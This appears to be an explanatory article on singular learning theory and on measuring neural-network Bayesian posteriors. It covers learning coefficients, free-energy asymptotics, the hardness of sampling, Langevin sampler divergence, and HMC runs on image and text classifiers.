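# Measuring the Bayesian posterior of a neural network to test singular learning theory

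## What is a network's Bayesian posterior, and what does singular learning theory predict about it?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings make identical predictions. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed the theory with students and collaborators from the end of the 1990s, using algebraic geometry. From about 2020, a group around Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne applied it to deep learning, where it offers an explanation of why very large networks can still predict well on new data.

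The central theorems of singular learning theory concern a network's Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over its weights given the data. Nobody can compute this distribution for networks of practical size, which are the ones people most want to apply the theorems to. Researchers therefore check the theorems on networks small or simple enough that they can find some part of the right answer by other means.

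### The posterior of a small regression network

Consider a network that takes in one number x and puts out one number, with a single hidden layer of H units in between:

f(x, w) = a_1 tanh(b_1 x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x)

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. Each unit has an incoming weight b and an outgoing weight a, so w stands for a list of d = 2H numbers. The task is regression, which means predicting a number y from x. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good*, turn such a network into a statistical model in the usual way, by supposing that y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance one:

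p(y | x, w) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−½ (y − f(x, w))²)

Suppose some source now generates n independent pairs (x, y). The likelihood of a setting w is the probability density that the formula gives to all the observed y values together. The loss L_n(w) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by n; here it comes to half the mean squared error plus a constant. A prior φ(w) states how plausible each setting was before any data arrived, for instance a uniform density over a large box. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

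p(w | data) = exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The normalising integral Z_n is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It measures how well the model, averaged over the prior, predicts the data. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. When comparing two models on the same data, a Bayesian favours the one with the lower free energy.

A Bayesian predicts a new y by averaging p(y | x, w) over the whole posterior instead of picking one setting of the weights. This average is the predictive distribution. When one more data point arrives, the free energy F_n rises by the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictive distribution had given to that point. The free energy is therefore a running total of these prediction errors.

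A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and β = 0 gives the prior. Values in between give a distribution less concentrated near the best-fitting weights than the ordinary posterior. F_n equals the average of nL_n under the tempered posterior, integrated over β from 0 to 1, so one can estimate the evidence by sampling at a range of temperatures.

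### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the model's predictions change as the weights move in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular, though failing the second matters more here.

The Fisher matrix of the one-unit network f = a tanh(bx) is singular at some weights and invertible at others. For this noise model, its entries are averages over x of products of pairs of the derivatives ∂f/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂f/∂b = a x / cosh²(bx). When a = 0, ∂f/∂b is zero for every x, so the matrix has a row of zeros. The same happens with ∂f/∂a when b = 0. At a = b = 1, neither derivative is zero for every x and they are not proportional, so the matrix is invertible.

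Larger networks have the same defect in several forms. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function, so a layer of H hidden units gives H! copies of every solution. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value. When two weight matrices are multiplied with no nonlinearity between them, multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Units with the ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, x), allow a similar rescaling, since doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. For feedforward ReLU networks, Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

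Some of these forms are more interesting than others. Swapping hidden units makes separate copies of a solution without flattening the loss around any of them, and ReLU rescaling is possible nearly everywhere in parameter space. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet called the generic symmetries boring. He emphasized instead that different solutions to the same task have different amounts of freedom, and that Bayesian inference is sensitive to the difference.

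### The volume law and the learning coefficient

To measure that freedom, let L(w) be the loss averaged over all possible data rather than over a sample, let w0 be a setting that minimises it, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) be the excess loss. Write V(ε) for the prior probability of all weights with K(w) < ε. In Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the central geometric fact is that, as ε shrinks to zero,

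V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, K is approximately quadratic near its single minimum, so the near-optimal weights form an ellipsoid with radius proportional to √ε and volume proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. In a singular model with a prior that is positive on the optimal weights, λ is at most d/2.

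With two weights, one can do the calculation by hand. If the true function is tanh(x), the one-unit network matches it at a = b = 1 and at the mirror image a = b = −1. Each point is the bottom of an ordinary bowl, so λ = 2/2 = 1. If y is pure noise, the true function is zero, and the excess loss is a²b² times a positive factor. This loss is zero everywhere on the cross formed by the lines a = 0 and b = 0. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region a²b² < ε has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), and the exponents in this formula give λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the region around the cross takes up 5.6% of the square, while the bowl a² + b² < ε takes up 0.008%.

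The network was the same in both cases. The learning coefficient λ depends on the model, the prior and the data source together, and for real data the source is unknown. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, considers this dependence a strength in theory, because the same model does generalise differently on different sources, but an obstacle in practice, because we can almost never know λ exactly.

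For a general network, λ can be found using Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities. The theorem guarantees new coordinates u, patch by patch, in which K becomes a product of powers u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior times the volume distortion of the coordinate change becomes |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| times a positive function. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. The function a²b² is already such a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = ½ and m = 2. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives a less obvious example, a three-weight network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, where λ = ¾, half of the regular value 3/2. Finding the coordinates takes separate algebra for each family of models, and mathematicians have done this for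 only some families.

The volume law also applies near a single setting of the weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) considers a small ball around a local minimum of L and measures the volume of weights in it whose loss is within a given tolerance of the loss at the minimum. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent with which this volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. For w1² + w2² the LLC at the origin is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area. For w1²w2⁴ it is ¼, so halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the optimal weights.

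### From volume to free energy

The free energy formula follows from the volume law in a few lines, if one ignores sampling noise. Take the factor exp(−nL_n(w0)) out of the evidence and replace what remains of the sample loss with K. The leftover integral is ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. It depends on w only through K, so one can add up the weights by excess loss t instead of by position, and integrating by parts turns it into n ∫ exp(−nt) V(t) dt. Only values of t around 1/n contribute much. Setting t = s/n and inserting the volume law gives

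c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ exp(−s) s^λ ds

The last integral is a constant. Taking minus the logarithm and restoring the factor set aside at the start,

F_n ≈ nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

with an error that stays of constant order as n grows. The first term measures fit. The second is a charge for complexity, and it is small when a large share of the prior fits nearly as well as the optimum.

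Most of the mathematical work is in justifying the step that ignores noise. The sample version of K differs from K by a random amount of order √(K/n). Near a singularity, this fluctuation, once rescaled, has no definite limit in the original coordinates, but in Hironaka's coordinates it converges to a Gaussian process. Watanabe shows that the fluctuation changes only the constant-order term of the formula.

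If the model is regular, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the complexity penalty is (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard formula for weighing fit against the number of parameters, uses this penalty. BIC would almost always reject a network with millions of weights. Murfet and colleagues call rejecting networks on these grounds a mathematical error, because BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian and is valid only for regular models. The singular and BIC penalties can differ widely even for the one-unit network, which has two weights. At n = 10,000, the BIC penalty is 9.2 units of free energy. If the data are pure noise, the singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, ignoring constants. The 2.2 comes from the log log n term, which people often drop.

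### Predictions that a test can check

1. The slope of the free energy. Plotted against log n, the quantity F_n − nL_n(w0) should approach a straight line of slope λ. The approach can be slow. For the one-unit network on pure noise, the formula itself implies an average slope of about 0.37 between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000, although λ = 0.5, because of the log log n term.

2. The generalisation error. The Bayes generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the true distribution to the predictive distribution. Its expected value is the expected growth of the free energy from n to n + 1 data points, after subtracting the part that no model could avoid. Since log(n + 1) − log n ≈ 1/n, it should be about λ/n, where a regular model would have d/(2n). The expectation runs over datasets; on any single dataset the error fluctuates by an amount that is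 itself of order 1/n, so a test has to average over many. It must also use the predictive distribution. For a single best-fitting setting of the weights the error is C/n, with a constant C that is generally larger than λ in singular models.

3. The scaled excess loss. At inverse temperature β, the posterior density of the excess loss t is roughly proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt) when m = 1. This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Hence nβ(E[L_n] − L_n(w0)), with the average taken over the tempered posterior, should tend to λ at β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved this in 2012 and bounded the noise: when the network can represent the truth, the random error has standard deviation below √(λ/(2 log n)) to leading order. At n = 10,000 this allows up to 0.16 on a λ of 0.5, but only about 3% on a λ of 50.

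4. Jumps between regions. The free energy formula holds for each region of weight space separately, with that region's own lowest loss and its own λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derive from this a principle of internal model selection: most of the posterior sits in the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n + constant. With few data a crude solution with a small λ can win. As n grows the loss term takes over, and the posterior moves to a more accurate and more complex solution.

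5. The shape of the posterior. In a regular model the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights, with a width that shrinks as 1/√n. Near a singular solution it does not. For the one-unit network on pure noise it forms a cross, and at a distance b from the centre each arm along the line a = 0 has a width proportional to 1/(√n |b|). No ellipse fits that at any sample size.

Most practical measurements use the scaled excess loss. The average of nL_n at β = 1/log n is Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), an estimate of the free energy that doesn't require knowing λ. WBIC matches only the leading terms of the free energy. When m exceeds one, it is too high on average, because the free energy contains the log log n term and the expected WBIC does not, as *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points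 out. Lau and colleagues made the idea local by keeping the samples near a trained setting of the weights with a Gaussian penalty on distance. Their LLC estimate is nβ times the gap between the average sampled loss and the loss at that setting. For large networks, they draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an approximate sampler that takes little compute.

Suppose the best region behaves like a sum of ten squares, so that its LLC is 5, and a rival region with a loss 0.01 higher behaves like a sum of eight squares, with an LLC of 4. If the constants are equal, the two free energies cross where 0.01n = log n, so the posterior jumps from the rival to the best region at roughly n = 650. If the constants differ by 2 in the rival's favour, the jump moves to about n = 880. The theory rarely supplies those constants, so its prediction of the order in which the posterior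 favours the regions is more reliable than its prediction of the sample size at which the jump happens. Murfet similarly conceded to Filan that, because the lower-order terms are unknown, the formula did not guarantee that jumps would appear even in toy systems, so somebody had to check.

### The conditions behind the theorems

The most important condition is that the model, the prior and the data source all stay fixed while n goes to infinity. The error terms are constant in n, but they may depend on the network in any way, and the theorems as stated give no sample size beyond which λ log n outweighs them. In practice, people enlarge the network along with the dataset, which is the main reason for the dispute over whether the limit applies at realistic sizes.

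The theory also requires that the data points be independent and that the weights lie in a bounded, closed region, which strictly speaking rules out a Gaussian prior over all of weight space. The prior should be positive on the optimal weights. The log of the ratio between the best-fitting density and p(y | x, w) must be an analytic function of w, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Networks with tanh units meet this last condition, but ReLU networks do not because ReLU has a corner. Pepin Lehalleur says that people usually pretend everything is close enough to analytic, and that this seems to work.

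The theory also requires a variance condition, which says that the mean of f², where f is that log ratio, is at most a constant multiple of the mean of f. This holds automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly or if the model is regular. It can fail when the network is singular and cannot represent the truth, and the free energy may then follow a different law. The condition is guaranteed for synthetic data generated by a known network, but not for photographs or text.

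The theorems describe the posterior, not the weights that gradient descent finds. Murfet told Filan that applying conclusions about the posterior to those weights is not yet theoretically justified. So even a correct λ/n law for Bayesian prediction would not establish how an ordinary trained network generalises.

### What counts as knowing the answer

A test needs something to compare the theory with, and the existing tests rely on three different sorts of reference.

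In the best case, we know the posterior exactly. For a network with two weights, we can integrate over a fine grid to compute the evidence, the predictive distribution and the shape of the posterior at every n, to any precision. We can then check every prediction in the list directly, including how large n must be before it holds.

The next possibility is a well-sampled posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw samples using a random walk that converges to the target distribution over time. They need only the ratio of posterior densities at two points, so the unknown evidence cancels. Good agreement between independent runs suggests that the samples are representative but does not prove it, because every run may have missed the same region. This happens with targets like a singular posterior that has narrow arms and many separate copies.

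We can also know λ exactly while knowing very little about the posterior. The main example is the deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its learning coefficient, and Lau and colleagues used it to check their estimates on networks with up to 100 million parameters. But λ is a single number that describes the limit of large n, so it does not give the evidence at a particular n or the proportion of the posterior in each region. A sampler that stays near one solution can return the right λ and still be badly wrong about the posterior as a whole.

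## Why can the posterior of a large network not be computed exactly?

A grid gives the exact posterior for two weights, but large networks pose four separate problems. They have too many weights to integrate over, and the usual Gaussian approximation to the integral fails at singular solutions. Sampling avoids the integral, but for some models sampling also appears to be hard. Finally, the theorems that guarantee convergence for the samplers that need the least compute assume that the gradient grows slowly, which is generally not true of deep networks.

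### Integrating over every weight

The evidence Z_n is an integral over all d weights. Alonzo Matamoros (2020), in *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods*, calls this integral the major problem of Bayesian inference and says it made the Bayesian approach impractical for many years, until statisticians took up MCMC. A grid with ten points per weight needs 10^d evaluations of the loss. The tanh network with ten hidden units has 20 weights, so a computer that evaluates a billion grid points per second would take about 3,000 years. Ten points per weight is also too few, because with n = 10,000 a regular posterior is about 0.01 wide in each direction, and a grid with a spacing of 0.2 would probably miss it.

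The output of this network is linear in the outgoing weights, so under a Gaussian prior the integral over them has a closed form. The ten incoming weights that remain need a grid of 10^10 points, which is feasible, but a network with 1,000 hidden units would still have 1,000 incoming weights, too many for a grid. In a deeper network, only the last layer's weights can be integrated out this way.

The evidence is the average of exp(−nL_n(w)) over the prior, so one could estimate it without a grid by drawing weights from the prior and taking the mean. This fails when λ is large, because only draws with an excess loss of about 1/n or less contribute much. By the volume law, these make up a fraction of roughly n^(−λ) of the prior, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. For the one-unit network on pure noise, the fraction is 5.6% at n = 10,000, so the method works well. For a network with λ =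 50, it is around 10^(−200) at the same n.

One can work out this fraction without the volume law for the symmetric binary perceptron, a one-layer network whose d weights are each +1 or −1. Each data point is a vector g of d random numbers, and a weight vector x fits it if |g·x| ≤ κ√d, where κ is a fixed margin. A solution is an x that fits all n data points. Every x has the same prior probability, and the likelihood is one if x is a solution and zero otherwise. The posterior is then uniform over the solutions, and the evidence is the fraction of weight vectors that are solutions.

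If the entries of g are standard Gaussians, then g·x/√d is a standard Gaussian variable Z for any fixed x, so the expected share is P(|Z| ≤ κ)^n. With κ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 500, this is 0.683^500, or about 10^(−83). There are still around 10^218 solutions, but drawing from the prior would never find one in practice.

We know the evidence for this model quite well. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024), in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, rely on an earlier result that the number of solutions is very likely to be within a polynomial factor of the expected number, as long as n/d, the number of data points per weight, is below the threshold at which solutions disappear (about 1.8 for κ = 1). But we can know how many solutions there are without knowing where they are, and the paper's main result is about the difficulty of drawing a typical one.

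### The Gaussian shortcut

The standard way to avoid the integral is the Laplace approximation. It replaces the loss near its lowest point ŵ with a quadratic bowl and integrates the resulting Gaussian exactly:

Z_n ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det A)

Here A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_n at ŵ. Its determinant is the product of the curvatures along the axes of the bowl. If the loss has zero curvature in even one direction, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite value for the evidence.

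In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) call a minimum with det A = 0 degenerate. The second derivatives at such a minimum don't determine how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks, so one needs the general volume law instead.

The minima of a large network can be degenerate in many ways besides the symmetries described earlier. If a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights have no effect. If a group of ReLU units is always active, it behaves like a linear layer, so its weights can vary in the same way that the factors of a matrix product can vary without changing the product. When two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Hitchcock and Hoogland list these as local or data-dependent degeneracies, which appear only in some parts of weight space or for some datasets.

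The computed Hessian rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero, because finite data and rounding errors perturb them. The Laplace formula therefore gives a finite but incorrect estimate of the evidence. An eigenvalue that is too small by a factor of 100 makes the estimate ten times too large, and a large network may have many such eigenvalues.

Another possible fix is to include the curvature of a Gaussian prior, which keeps the determinant away from zero, but this can also give badly wrong results. One example has two weights, a and b, with excess loss a²b² and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. The posterior peaks at the origin, where a²b² has no curvature, so only the prior contributes to the determinant. The Laplace formula then gives exactly 1 for the integral of exp(−na²b²) over the prior, for every n. At n = 10,000 the true value is 0.032. The correct complexity penalty is therefore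 3.4 units of free energy, while this version of Laplace gives 0 and BIC gives 9.2.

### Hardness of sampling in the worst case

MCMC needs neither the evidence nor the Hessian. Alonzo Matamoros gives the standard convergence theorem for chains with finitely many states. If the chain can reach every state from every other and doesn't cycle, its distance from the target distribution after t steps is at most Cα^t, for some constant C and some α below one. The theorem gives no estimate of how close α is to one, so for a network the number of steps needed could grow exponentially with the number of weights. This raises the question of whether a better algorithm could always avoid such growth.

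For some statistical models, there is almost certainly no fast way to sample from the posterior, even approximately. Tosh and Dasgupta (2019), in *The Relative Complexity of Maximum Likelihood Estimation, MAP Estimation, and Sampling*, prove that, under certain conditions, approximate posterior sampling is at least as hard as finding parameters that nearly maximise the likelihood. They copy the dataset k times, which raises the likelihood to the power k, just as a tempered posterior with β = k does, and concentrates the posterior around the maximum. A fast sampler run on the copied data would then return near-optimal parameters for the original data, so sampling must be hard whenever finding such parameters is hard.

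The number of copies needed depends on the prior. If the prior probability of landing within 0.05 of the best log-likelihood is 10^(−100), the bound implies that about 4,700 copies are enough to put 99% of the posterior within 0.1 of the best. The number grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of this probability, so the argument works even when good parameters are very rare. It fails if the probability is, for example, doubly exponentially small. The proof also requires that small changes in the parameters do not change the likelihood too abruptly.

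Tosh and Dasgupta apply the argument to two families of models, neither of which is a neural network. The first is topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximately sample a topic model's posterior unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP. The second is mixtures of two spherical Gaussians with equal variance, for which they show that sampling is NP-hard under commonly used priors. Both results are for the worst case, where an adversary may choose the data, so sampling could still be fast on data that really came from such a model.

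Sampling is sometimes easier than optimisation. *Sampling can be faster than optimization* describes a class of nonconvex functions for which the computation needed grows linearly with the dimension for sampling but exponentially for optimisation. This is compatible with the copying argument, because copying the data makes the target distribution much sharper, and the sharper distribution may be harder to sample than the original. *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (Talwar, 2019) proves that some families of functions are easy to optimise but NP-hard to sample, while others are the reverse. For some families, the difficulty of sampling also changes abruptly with temperature.

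### A network that is easy to train but hard to sample

An average-case result is more relevant to neural networks, because it concerns typical random data instead of data chosen to be difficult. For the symmetric binary perceptron, polynomial-time algorithms can find solutions when there are few enough data points per weight. But El Alaoui and Gamarnik show that two broad classes of algorithms cannot sample solutions even approximately uniformly if the ratio of data points to weights stays fixed as the network grows, however small that ratio is.

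The reason is that almost all solutions are isolated. Earlier work proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of them differ from every other solution in a number of weights proportional to d. A typical solution is therefore unlikely to survive even a slight change to the data. With κ = 1 and a random perturbation 1% as large as the data, each constraint that the solution satisfied has only about a 0.3% chance of failing, but with 10,000 constraints, the chance that none fails is less than one in a trillion. Because the old solution was isolated, there is usually no new one nearby. El Alaoui and Gamarnik prove that after a tiny change to the data, most of the posterior has moved by a distance proportional to d.

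A stable algorithm's output changes little when its input changes little. For the output to have nearly the right distribution both before and after the perturbation, that distribution would have to move about as far as the posterior does. It moves much less, so it must be far from the posterior in at least one of the two cases.

Quite a few methods are stable. El Alaoui and Gamarnik mention iterative algorithms with smooth enough update rules that run for a fixed number of steps. Sequential samplers, which draw one weight at a time given the previous ones, are stable if their estimates of the conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the data. The same holds for samplers based on diffusion models. The proof also covers Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) that have either bounded depth and not too many gates, or polynomially many gates and a depth that grows slightly more slowly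 than log d.

The proof does not cover every polynomial-time algorithm. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed, but proving this would separate the complexity classes P and #P, which is far out of reach. A Markov chain that flips one weight at a time and stays within the solutions fails because it can never leave an isolated solution. Simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, can cross between solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik expect it to take exponentially long but leave the question open.

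These results imply that the solutions efficient algorithms find are unusual. *Hardness of sampling* left open the possibility that an algorithm might sometimes find an isolated solution, though not with the right probabilities. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility for the one-sided version of the model, which requires g·x ≥ κ√d. A stable algorithm that finds a solution with probability approaching one finds an isolated solution with probability approaching zero. Even a stable algorithm that often fails to find any solution can find an isolated one with probability at most about 0.84. Researchers widely believe that nearly all solutions of the one-sided model are isolated too, but they have proved it only for the symmetric model.

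The leading explanation for where trained solutions come from is that a small minority of solutions form large, well-connected clusters, and that algorithms end up in these. Gong and colleagues cite a proof by Abbe, Li and Sly that the symmetric model has such a cluster when there are few data points per weight, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. In this model, we can infer almost nothing about a typical draw from the posterior from successful training. If large networks behaved in the same way, measurements around trained weights would describe a region with a negligible share of the posterior, and Murfet's caution about applying posterior theorems to trained weights would matter a great deal.

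It is not clear that ordinary networks behave like the perceptron. The perceptron's weights are discrete, so a solution can be completely cut off from all others, whereas an ordinary network's weights vary continuously and its singular solutions often form connected lines or surfaces. The perceptron's data are also pure noise, and its likelihood rules out any weight vector that violates any constraint. Researchers have proved that fast sampling is possible for some other networks, so the perceptron shows that a network can be easy to train but hard to sample from, but not that this is true in general.

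### Langevin samplers and fast-growing gradients

The remaining obstacle concerns the samplers that people actually use on large networks. Most of them derive from the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random process that drifts towards higher posterior density while noise pushes it around. Under mild conditions, the posterior π is its stationary distribution. A computer has to simulate the process in steps of some size h:

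new w = w + (h/2) ∇log π(w) + √h × Gaussian noise

This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. "Unadjusted" means it accepts every step without checking it. SGLD is the same algorithm with the gradient estimated from a small batch of data.

Hitchcock and Hoogland examine the assumptions behind the convergence theorems for these algorithms. Many of the theorems require a global Lipschitz condition, under which the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. The gradient can then grow at most linearly with distance from the origin. Other theorems instead require an auxiliary function V that has bounded second derivatives and is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as the squared length of the gradient. V can grow at most quadratically, so the gradient again grows at most linearly.

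Deep linear networks violate both conditions. If every weight in a network with N layers doubles, the product of its weight matrices grows by a factor of 2^N, and for large weights the squared error grows by a factor of about 2^(2N). Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The theorems apply to a one-layer network, whose gradient is linear, but with two layers the gradient is cubic. Adding a Gaussian prior doesn't help, because it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

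The Lipschitz condition can also fail for nonlinear networks. It fails for the one-unit network a tanh(bx), because the derivative of the loss with respect to b grows as a² when b is fixed at a nonzero value.

A Langevin chain can diverge even when the density has a single peak and very thin tails, as with the density proportional to exp(−x⁴/2). Without the noise, a Langevin step takes x to x − hx³. If h = 0.01 and x = 20, the next position is −60, then 2,100, then about −93 million. Each step moves toward the peak but overshoots it by more than the last. This happens whenever |x| is greater than √(2/h), which is about 14 here. A smaller step size raises this threshold, but Gaussian noise can in principle push the chain past any threshold, so the chain has some chance of escaping to infinity at every step size.

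How much this matters in practice depends on how likely the chain is to escape. At h = 0.01, a jump from the centre past the threshold in one step would require a noise term of about 140 standard deviations, which would never occur in a real run. At h = 1, the threshold is only 1.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of one, so the chain would escape quickly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem from *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) as showing that the unadjusted algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The original theorem is narrower and concerns one-dimensional processes whose drift or noise grows at least as fast as some power of x above one. When a fixed, finite simulated time is divided into more and more steps, the average of |x|^p over all possible runs goes to infinity for every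 p ≥ 1. This happens because some runs, with exponentially small total probability, reach positions large enough to dominate the average. Almost every individual run still converges to the true path as the steps shrink.

An average over a realistic number of runs can therefore be accurate even though the theoretical average is infinite in the limit. Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009), in *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients*, prove this for a large class of one-dimensional processes if the number of runs grows as the square of the number of steps. For the process with drift −x³, they used 512 steps and about 262,000 runs to estimate the mean of x² at time one and got 0.4537, compared with 0.4529 from a much finer simulation.

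Strong noise can still make a simulation fail. Hutzenthaler and colleagues also simulated a process whose noise is proportional to x, with 1,000 steps per run and 100,000 runs per average. At one high noise level, five of their ten averages overflowed. The other five looked reasonable, falling between 0.51 and 0.55, but the correct value was 1.54. So the fact that a sampler didn't overflow is not good evidence that it worked.

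To prevent the divergence, one can shrink the step when the gradient is large, discard runs that wander too far, or add a Metropolis–Hastings test. The test compares the posterior density before and after a proposed step and usually rejects a step to a much less probable point. It would practically never accept the jump from 20 to −60. HMC, which researchers have run on image classifiers, normally includes such a test, but the exact version requires computing the loss on the full dataset at every proposal. SGLD takes little compute because it avoids this. The test also doesn't make a chain move quickly between distant regions of the posterior.

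Hitchcock and Hoogland have shown that the usual guarantees of global convergence do not apply to deep linear networks. This does not mean that a sampler started at a good solution must fail to explore its surroundings, and they found that SGLD and its variants, with well-chosen step sizes, can recover known local learning coefficients in such networks. They regard explaining this success as an open theoretical problem. Convergence might be provable if the weights had to stay in a bounded region, where the gradient cannot grow without limit, but their samplers use only a Gaussian pull towards the starting point. Without a bounded region, their runs also fall outside Watanabe's theorems. They suggest that the central issue is which region a chain effectively explores in practice.

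## How good are the best posterior samples from realistic networks?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) computes gradients on the full dataset and tests every proposed move. This takes so much computation that few people have tried HMC on networks of practical design. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did so for an image classifier and a text classifier in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), and other researchers have since re-examined the samples they released.

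### How HMC works

HMC treats the weights w as the position of a particle moving over a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. Let f(w) be the log likelihood plus the log prior, which equals the log posterior density up to an additive constant. Each iteration has three stages.

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number for each weight.

2. Simulate the particle's motion for a total time τ in leapfrog steps of size Δ. Each step updates the momentum by half a step, m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then moves the weights to w + Δm, then updates the momentum by another half step using the gradient at the new position.

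3. Accept the end point w′, with momentum m′, with probability min(1, exp(f(w′) − f(w) + ½|m|² − ½|m′|²)). After a rejection, the chain stays at w.

Exact motion would conserve the energy ½|m|² − f(w), so the chain would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, and the acceptance test corrects for the error. With just one leapfrog step per iteration, the weights move by Δm + (Δ²/2)∇f(w), which is the Langevin step with h = Δ². HMC's advantage comes from taking many steps before redrawing the momentum, which carries the particle much further than a random walk would.

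Izmailov and colleagues set the trajectory length to τ = πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior on each weight. If the posterior were a Gaussian of the same width as the prior, each weight would oscillate with period 2πα. After time τ, a quarter of a period, its position would be α times its starting momentum, which doesn't depend on its starting position. They argue that this Gaussian case is a reasonable guide because the prior largely determines the scale of the posterior in big networks. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of Δ = 10^(−5), one iteration takes 70,248 leapfrog steps.

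### The 2021 runs

Izmailov and colleagues ran the image classifier, a 20-layer network called ResNet-20-FRN, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The text classifier, a CNN-LSTM with convolutional and recurrent layers, classified film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative.

They changed the image classifier in two ways to give it a well-behaved posterior. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with filter response normalisation (FRN), which treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. Swish is analytic, so this network does not violate the analyticity condition of singular learning theory as ReLU networks do.

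The team spread the computation over 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's machine learning chips, and used up to 10^5 leapfrog steps per iteration. A single CIFAR-10 sample took about an hour. They ran three chains on 40,960 training images, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total this took as much computation as 60 million epochs, or passes through the training data, compared with the 500 epochs they used to train the same network by gradient descent. On IMDB they kept 400 samples from each of three chains, at 105 seconds per sample.

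To check whether the chains had converged, they used R-hat, which compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. For any single number, such as one weight or one predicted probability, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain means. With M chains of N samples each,

R-hat = ((M + 1)/M) × ((N − 1)/N + V/W) − (N − 1)/(MN)

If all chains sample the same distribution, V is small and R-hat is close to 1. If each chain is stuck in its own region, V is large compared with W, and R-hat is large. For three chains of 240 samples, R-hat reaches 1.1 when V is about 8% of W. The chain means then differ by roughly 28% of the spread within a chain, so the chains can disagree noticeably even when R-hat is just below 1.1.

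About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most individual weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one, which shows that the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

### How predictions can mix when weights do not

This can happen in the one-unit network a tanh(bx). Suppose the true function is tanh(x), and one chain stays near a = b = 1 while another stays near the mirror-image solution, a = b = −1, with a spread of 0.01 in each weight. R-hat for either weight is then about 30,000, even though the two chains make almost the same predictions.

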